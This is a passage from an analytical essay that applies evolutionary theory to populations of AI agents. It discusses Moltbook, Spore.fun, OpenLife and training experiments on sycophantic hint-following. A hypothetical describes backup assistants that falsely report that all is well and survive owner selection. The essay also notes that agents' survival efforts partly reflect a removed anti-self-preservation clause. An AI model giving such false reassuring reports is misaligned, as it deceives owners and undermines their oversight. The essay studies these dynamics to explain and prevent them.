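Posts can influence later posts even when no agent remembers anything, because the site stores the text. An agent may read a popular post, imitate it and forget it, and another agent may then imitate the imitation. That would be enough for inheritance among posts. An agent's private notes can be under selection, as in the memory experiments, only if the agent keeps them between visits. Memory files stay on the owners' machines, so researchers can't tell from the public record how many agents had them.

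Shared files can also carry information from one agent to another. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a test. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026), which draws on published investigations, reports that a later agent inherited the work of the agent that had started the effort and went on to direct hundreds of others. Findings could therefore outlast the agents that made them. These agents were being evaluated, not deployed, and a scorer was present, so the incident isn't evidence about populations that run without a score.

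### How much people steered

People may have caused some of what looked like spontaneous behaviour on Moltbook. Feng and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Ning Li used the timing of activity to separate human influence from autonomous behaviour, and found that people had started many of the viral episodes. For example, if an owner tells an agent to found a religion, the first post reflects the owner's idea, although other agents may spread it without further human help.

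The number of people involved is also unclear. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 owners controlled the 1.5 million agents registered in the first days, an average of about 88 each. One person had shown that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts. But *Form Without Function* identified 106,916 owners' X accounts and found that 99.99 per cent were linked to just one agent.

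The two counts may be consistent. Only about 121,000 agents posted during the 40 days, so most of the 1.5 million registered accounts probably did nothing. Also, 98.8 per cent of the linked X accounts still had the default picture and the median account had no followers, so some people may have created several just to link them.

The number of owners matters for the same reason as the number of templates people copy from. If one person sets up 88 agents, all of them may disappear at once when that person loses interest. Counting the agents individually would then exaggerate the evidence, because one person's decision would be counted 88 times. The test of whether tone predicts survival would therefore need to group agents by owner.

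### Populations in which agents can die

Unlike Moltbook, Spore.fun has a rule that an agent must succeed to stay. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network launched it in December 2024. Each agent issues its own cryptocurrency token, promotes it on X and pays for its computing from the proceeds. If the token's total value reaches $500,000, the software creates offspring with a copy of the parent's settings. If the token doesn't reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent destroys itself.

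Spore.fun's design meets all three of Lewontin's conditions for selection. The software is supposed to make small random changes to the copied settings, such as how often an agent posts, so agents should differ and pass on their differences. Each agent also has an explicit score, its token's market value, with a threshold that the designers chose. This score is a fitness function, although traders decide what raises it.

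In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) studied the project using its posts, its transactions and interviews with its developers. The original agent had two offspring, Adam and Eve, and later generations had six, four and one. By 18 May 2025, all 13 descendants had died, leaving only the original agent, so no inherited change had lasted.

The successes are also hard to attribute to traits. Adam and Eve had identical code, although the plan called for random changes, and money poured into both tokens almost immediately after launch. Hu and Rong conclude that market hype affected agents' prospects more than any trait in their original design. With so few agents, even a useful trait could easily have disappeared by chance.

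Much of the adaptation came from the developers. Automated traders wiped out one generation by buying up new tokens the moment they appeared. The developers wrote the first patch, then revised the launch procedure when that patch annoyed legitimate buyers. Hu and Rong describe the defences as part of an evolutionary arms race, but the population became better protected because the developers redesigned it, as they might redesign any product after an attack.

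Adam and Eve did come to differ without any change to their code. When a developer proposed letting the community contribute to their offspring's design, Adam rejected the idea and Eve welcomed it. Hu and Rong attribute the split to about two weeks of different experiences stored in memory. The stored conversations also made the agents easy to influence. People found that an agent would start using an insult if they repeated it often enough.

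In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) built a smaller system in which agents can die but don't reproduce. Their six main agents run on a modified version of OpenClaw and have no assigned task. Every call to the language model uses part of a fixed monthly budget, and the researchers treat an exhausted budget as death. They also removed some of OpenClaw's defaults, including a clause against self-preservation, so any efforts to survive partly reflect the design.

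The agents changed a good deal over about twelve weeks. After mass posting drew little response, they moved towards building relationships and writing what only they could produce. Another part of the software reviews what each agent has done and revises its written policy, keeping only changes that recur across several episodes. This rule determines which habits are retained, so it can change an agent's behaviour while all six agents keep running.

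The researchers sometimes stepped in as well. Early on, one agent woke every five minutes and spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. Under a strict survival rule, such an agent might have died. The researchers instead lengthened the interval, and the agent then named itself "sami" and rewrote its self-description as a message to the next self that would wake up. Masumori and colleagues call the project a proof of concept, not a controlled experiment, and say that people created accounts and repaired failures throughout.

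Six agents are too few to show whether a limited budget selects for any trait. If three were thrifty and three wasteful, losing one agent for any reason would change the thrifty share from 50 per cent to either 60 or 40. Any selection would also only remove agents, since none of them leaves copies.

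## How selection changes the explanation of unplanned behaviour

Suppose 10,000 people each run an assistant in the same agent ecosystem. In January, about 1 per cent of the assistants end their replies with "You're in good hands." By July, 60 per cent do, and no owner remembers asking for it. The spread of the phrase isn't by itself evidence of selection, because groups of language models can converge even when no agent is removed or replaced. Other causes could produce the same rise, and they call for different responses.

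### Five explanations of one phrase

The phrase could come from training, if many owners switched that spring to a new model that tends to produce it. It could have spread by drift, if owners copied each other's persona files at random and the files containing the phrase happened to be copied more often. Transmission bias would be the cause if the model added the phrase whenever it tidied a file, and implicit selection would be the cause if owners kept or copied assistants more often because of the phrase. Or a designer may have put it into a checklist that the agents download.

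In the table, clearing memory means deleting an agent's notes and logs but leaving its model, persona file and instructions alone.

| Cause | Direction of change | Speed | Dependence on the retention rule | After owners clear the memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit from training | Towards the model's usual wording, in every group that runs on it | Immediate once agents run on the model | None in deployment | The phrase is back in the first replies |
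| Drift | None in particular, so repeated runs end with different phrases | Slow in large groups, fast if everyone copies from a few files | Needs copying or removal, but no preference | A phrase stored only in memory disappears, and a different one may spread next |
| Transmission bias | Towards the wording the model adds when it rewrites, from any starting point | Depends on how often agents rewrite, and usually fastest at the start | None | The phrase returns gradually as agents write new notes |
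| Implicit selection | Towards whatever the people or software doing the keeping favour | Slow while the phrase is rare, then faster | Strong, since another rule could favour another phrase | The phrase stays if it is in the persona file, but has to arise and spread again if it was only in memory |
| Designer's instruction | Towards the wording in the instruction | At the next update | None | The phrase returns when the agent next reads the instruction |

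Clearing an agent's memory doesn't distinguish between all five explanations. A phrase in a persona file survives whether it got there by luck or because owners liked it. A fresh agent with no persona file, memory or downloaded instructions is a better test for a habit from training, because little besides the model could produce the phrase.

Records from the months in between also help distinguish selection from rewriting. If rewriting adds the phrase to 10 per cent of the remaining files each week, its share rises from 1 to 65 per cent in ten weeks and then levels off. If files with the phrase leave 1.2 copies each week for every one left by other files, the share is only 6 per cent after ten weeks, 28 per cent after 20 and 71 per cent after 30. A slow start followed by a steep rise therefore fits selection better than rewriting, though it would also fit agents picking up the phrase from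 each other's posts.

Asking agents to explain their behaviour is less useful when selection has shaped it. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) argues that groups of language-model agents are unusually open to study because researchers can read their messages and question them. But an assistant that explains a phrase it uses as kindness has no record of the blunter assistants that other owners deleted.

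Several causes can also act in sequence. A developer might notice that assistants with the phrase keep more users and add it to every assistant's instructions. The July figure would then result from an instruction that the developer added because of which assistants users had kept.

### Traits that outlast the selection behind them

An agent under no selection today may still carry traits that earlier selection favoured. This is called inherited adaptation. For example, if a developer trained a model on users' ratings and reassuring answers scored well, the model will reassure even an owner who never rates, copies or deletes anything.

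In an experiment reported in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026), sixteen agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet gathered food, traded and fought on a grid of 81 squares. Every agent used up a fixed amount of food each turn and died if it ran out. The prompt listed the possible actions but contained no advice on strategy.

Pasichnyk varied the food cost to see whether cooperation peaks under moderate pressure, as performance does under moderate stress according to the Yerkes-Dodson law in psychology. Agents completed 11 and 12 trades in two games at a cost of 2, 29 trades at a cost of 5, and 8 trades at a cost of 7. This is weak evidence for a peak, because most settings had only one game and the game at a cost of 7 ended after 20 turns instead of 60, which left less time to trade. Two earlier games at a cost of 2, on a previous version of the software, produced 37 and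 4 trades.

Agents died in the games, but no strategy passed from one game to the next, so the deaths in one game could not have shaped the agents in another. Pasichnyk attributes the trading and fighting to the model's training, which he compares to "genetic memory". This is reasonable because the design had few other sources of strategy. The prompt may also have contributed, since it told the agents they were in a survival arena and offered attacking as an option. Running the same games on several models would test the attribution more directly.

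Whether training counts as selection depends on what the population is. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) treat each pair of a prompt and a possible answer as one member of a population. A pair's fitness is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If a step raises the probability of a reassuring answer to a prompt from 2 to 3 per cent, that pair's fitness is 1.5.

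With these definitions, they derive the Price equation for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model's answers earn rewards. A reassuring sentence is equally reassuring whichever version of the model wrote it, so the transmission term is zero and the selection term accounts for the whole change. Because this result follows from the definitions, even a change caused by random noise in training would appear in the selection term. The equation alone therefore can't show that the reward favoured reassurance.

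Traits inherited through a model also last unusually long. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, built tiny language models that write out the code and training text for their own successors. The parts of that text under selection adapted, and the rest drifted. Copying a model's weights, by contrast, gives an exact copy that can't evolve. A habit stored in a deployed model's weights therefore lasts after selection stops, until someone retrains or replaces the model, whereas an unselected sentence in a frequently rewritten persona file might fade.

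Past selection can therefore explain what these agents do even if they are under no selection now.

### Selection of a trait and selection for a trait

A trait can also spread through selection without causing the advantage that makes it spread. *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) distinguishes selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it. Selection *of* a trait means that individuals with the trait are fitter on average than those without it, while selection *for* a trait means that having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better.

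*On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga, 2011) describes the child's toy that Sober uses to illustrate the distinction. The toy is a cylinder with three levels, and the holes between the levels get smaller towards the bottom. The small balls are red, the medium ones blue and the large ones yellow. After the toy is shaken, all the red balls are at the bottom. There has been selection of red balls and of small balls, but selection only for smallness, because a small green ball would have fallen through and a large red one would not.

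When people install a flattering persona file for the search tool bundled with it, there is selection for the tool but only selection of the flattery, which spreads because it is in the same file. A researcher could test this by removing the flattery from half the copies and checking whether owners keep those copies as often as the unchanged ones.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nothing in nature settles which of two linked traits is being selected for, because nature has no intentions and there are no general laws about which traits are fitter. Sober replies that causes settle it, as the size of the holes does in the toy. In a skill registry, the ranking code is part of the cause, and the registry's operators can inspect it. Owners do have intentions, but they are harder to study because they may be wrong about why they kept an assistant.

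Researchers must also decide how broadly to describe the trait. If "I'll take care of it" keeps users just as well, selection is for reassurance rather than a particular phrase. But a description that is too broad no longer explains anything. Artiga discusses Goode and Griffiths's objection that a similar argument about why frogs snap at flies, taken far enough, implies that the frog's eye detects "a fitness-enhancing thing". Explaining the phrase as something that makes owners keep assistants is likewise true but uninformative.

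Soubki and colleagues tested how training can select a trait that the reward does not target. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, they gave some answers a trait that had no effect on the reward but was more common among good answers. The trait spread as training favoured good answers. When they made the trait more common among bad answers, it declined.

They also trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic with four options. Each question came with a hint from a user, and only correct answers earned a reward. Models trained on hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. Models trained on hints that were right 10 or 25 per cent of the time, or on no hints, showed almost no such effect.

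Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking because agreement with the user was not part of the reward rule. But following the hints probably caused some of the rewards. A model that guesses among four options is right 25 per cent of the time, while one that follows hints that are 50 per cent accurate is right twice as often. On Sober's definition, there was therefore selection for following hints, even though the designers rewarded only correctness.

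Lewens (2010), in *The natures of selection*, criticises Sober's distinction. He argues that Sober sometimes equates selection with differences in fitness and sometimes with selection for properties, and that some cases blur the line between selection and drift. Suppose a population has two persona files. The first always leaves one copy, and the second leaves either none or two, with equal chances. Both average one copy, but the second file's share of the next round will be either zero or two thirds, so its average share falls from half to one third. Its variability puts it at a disadvantage, so it is hard to say whether its decline is selection or luck. The effect shrinks in large populations, so it matters mainly where owners copy from only a few files.

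### By-products and sorting

A habit may also come from the way a system fits together. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm*, criticised biologists for dividing organisms into separate traits and proposing an adaptive story for each. Spandrels are the tapering spaces that form when builders set a dome on rounded arches. Those in St Mark's in Venice exist because of the arches, although their mosaics fit so well that the spaces look planned.

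An agent's reassuring phrase could be a by-product of this kind. Suppose a developer requires every reply to end with a closing line, and the model fills that line with reassurance when it has nothing left to add. Owners may like the tidy format and not care about the phrase. If they banned it, the model would probably just write "Happy to help" instead, because a compulsory closing line must contain some wording. By contrast, an owner could easily separate a flattering file from a search tool, because they share a package only by accident.

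Queller (1995) called Gould and Lewontin's paper against adaptationism an opinion piece and a polemic, and thought other biologists had answered its arguments well. Its warning is still useful for studying agents, because it is easy to think of a reason why users might like almost any habit. A claim of selection is more convincing if it predicts something new, for example that the phrase will become less common among agents whose owners prefer blunt answers.

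Even a real difference in survival may be unrelated to owners' preferences. *The hierarchical expansion of sorting and selection* (Vrba and Gould, 1986) uses "sorting" to mean that some kinds of individual have more births or fewer deaths than others, whatever the cause. Selection is one possible cause, but the cause can also lie at a higher or lower level.

Suppose 1,000 assistants run on one model and 80 per cent of them use the phrase, while another 1,000 run on a second model and 20 per cent use it, so the overall share is 50 per cent. If the second model's developer shuts it down to save money and its assistants stop working, the share among the remaining assistants rises to 80 per cent in a day. The assistants have been sorted, but no owner preferred the phrase and the developer didn't consider it.

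The cause can also be inside the assistants. If a faulty skill keeps crashing, owners may give up on the assistants that have it, and any phrase common among those assistants will become rarer. The selection term in the Price equation would be non-zero in both cases, because it measures which variants left more copies, not why.

### Criteria that people apply without meaning to

When people choose which agents to keep, they can produce behaviour that nobody intended, as in Darwin's unconscious selection. If thousands of owners drop assistants that annoy them, and blunt ones annoy them more often, the assistants that remain will tend to be less blunt, even if nobody set out to make them so. An investigator would learn more by asking which assistants people dropped, and why, than by looking for someone who wanted the softer phrasing. This can happen even if the agents have nothing at stake.

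Approval is also a poor substitute for a correctness check, particularly when errors take a long time to discover. Suppose 1,000 assistants manage their owners' backups. In 100 cases the backups have failed, but the assistant reports every month that all is well. The other 900 assistants check carefully and send warnings about small problems. Each month, 1 per cent of owners need their backup, so about one owner in the first group discovers the failure and drops the assistant. The warnings annoy 5 per cent of owners in the second group, who drop their assistants.

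After a year, about 89 of the falsely reassuring assistants and 486 of the careful ones remain. The share giving false reports has risen from 10 to 15 per cent, even though every owner who discovered a false report removed the assistant that gave it. A monthly test that restored one file from each backup would have found the failures in the first month.

The speed of a change can rule out some explanations. Suppose the phrase had spread from 1 to 60 per cent of replies in six hours. If owners review their assistants once a week, very few would have made a choice in that time. If assistants that use the phrase were copied 1.2 times for every 1.0 copies of those that don't, the rise would take about 27 weekly reviews, or half a year, so owners gradually replacing their assistants can't be the cause.

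Selection among posts could be fast enough to produce such a jump, because agents that check a feed every half hour go through 12 rounds in six hours. The phrase would spread that far if, in each round, posts containing it led to about 1.5 times as many new posts as other posts did. On Moltbook, where votes had little to do with content, selection would have to depend on what agents imitate rather than on votes. A new instruction is a simpler explanation. Luck could also explain the jump if most agents were reading the same few posts at the top of the feed.

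### Choosing a remedy

*AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) groups the influences on an agent's behaviour into its own attributes, the constraints of its environment and the feedback it receives. In its account, the model enables behaviour but does not determine it. Someone who wants to get rid of the phrase could change the model, the rules by which agents interact or the retention rule, which roughly correspond to the three groups.

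Changing the model is the natural remedy for a habit learned in training, and it can also stop the model from adding the phrase when it rewrites files. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer shows an unwanted trait. With a penalty of 0.2, for example, a correct answer would earn 1 without the phrase and 0.8 with it. They didn't test the penalty, and it works only for traits that developers already suspect and can measure. They therefore recommend tracking unwanted traits throughout training, as well as testing the finished model.

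New interaction rules can change behaviour while the model stays the same. In one of Pasichnyk's games, food was cheap and agents could reproduce if another agent accepted their proposal. The agents made no attacks, compared with 76 and 85 in the two ordinary games with the same food cost. Reproduction may not be the only cause, because this game also had a smaller map and fewer turns, and it let agents send messages. If agents are picking up the phrase from each other's posts, showing each agent more varied posts might slow its spread.

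The remedy for selection is to change how owners decide which assistants to keep, for instance by having them check a sample of completed tasks instead of relying on their impressions. This would stop the phrase from gaining an advantage, but it wouldn't remove the phrase from files that already contain it. If files are copied faithfully and owners become indifferent to the phrase, a share of 60 per cent will stay near 60 per cent, apart from drift. To lower the share, owners would have to favour files without the phrase, or someone would have to edit the files.

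The wrong remedy can fail even when people apply it consistently. Suppose that each week the model adds the phrase to 10 per cent of the files that lack it, and that owners, who dislike the phrase, copy files without it 1.2 times as often as files with it. The two effects balance when 60 per cent of files contain the phrase. An observer might conclude from this high share that owners like the phrase, even though they are selecting against it. Turning off the automatic rewriting would let the owners' existing preference gradually remove the phrase.

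### A test that could separate the explanations

Researchers could test for selection on the phrase with volunteer owners, but they would first have to decide which unit to count. In *Individuality and adaptation across levels of selection*, Gould and Lloyd (1999) distinguish replicators, which pass on their structure through copying, from interactors, whose interactions with the environment affect how much copying occurs. They regard interactors as the causal units of selection. Here, the running assistant is the interactor because the owner judges it, and its persona file is the replicator because the owner copies it. The researchers could count persona files, as long as they also recorded how owners responded to the assistants.

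Next, they would measure inheritance by randomly giving new owners copies of files from assistants that use the phrase or from assistants that don't. If assistants running on the first set of files used the phrase in 70 per cent of replies and those running on the second set used it in 20 per cent, the files would account for the difference of 50 percentage points. If both groups used it in 60 per cent, the phrase would be coming from something other than the files, and selection among files could not change how common it is. Najarro and colleagues point out that researchers can edit or remove an agent's memory files and replay its interactions, and this method could also show whether the phrase is stored in memory.

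The third step compares the real files with a neutral shadow population that has the same number of copies and deletions and the same rewriting. By simulating this population 1,000 times, the researchers could see how often chance and rewriting together produce a rise as large as the real one.

The last step is to randomise which files are kept. The researchers could set up 20 separate communities of 500 owners each, with the phrase in half of the files at the start. In ten communities, owners would keep and copy files as they liked. The researchers would pair each of the other ten with one of these. Every week, the software would count the files replaced in the first community of each pair and replace the same number at random in the second. All 20 communities would use the same model, instructions and rewriting.

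| Cause | Communities where owners choose | Communities with random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Habit from training | Phrase common from the first day | The same |
| Drift | Rises in some communities and falls in others | The same |
| Transmission bias | Rises | Rises about as fast |
| Implicit selection for the phrase | Rises on average | No change on average |
| Designer's instruction | Jumps when the instruction arrives | The same |

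The number of communities limits what the experiment can detect. If the final share typically varies by about 10 percentage points between communities in the same group, the two groups would have to differ by 12 or 13 points for the experiment to have a good chance of detecting the effect. An advantage of 1.2 copies to 1.0 would raise the share from 50 to 86 per cent in ten weeks, which is easily large enough. A 1 per cent advantage would raise it only to 52.5 per cent, which the experiment would probably not detect.

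A file may still top the registry's list through early luck, and its visibility could mislead the researchers. If all ten choosing communities used one registry, the same lucky file could spread in all of them and look like the result of selection. Each community would therefore need its own list, with some lists in random order. If the phrase spread only in communities whose lists were ranked by downloads, the ranking would be a more likely cause than the owners' tastes.

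The phrase could also spread because of other features of the files that contain it. To rule this out, the researchers could start with pairs of files that are identical except for the phrase. Owners might also edit their files after copying them, so the log would have to include those edits.

Under random replacement, owners who keep losing assistants they like may use them less or leave the experiment, and those who stay may be unusually tolerant. The researchers could reduce this problem by paying owners to finish, replacing only a few files per week, and including files in the final count even if their owners leave.
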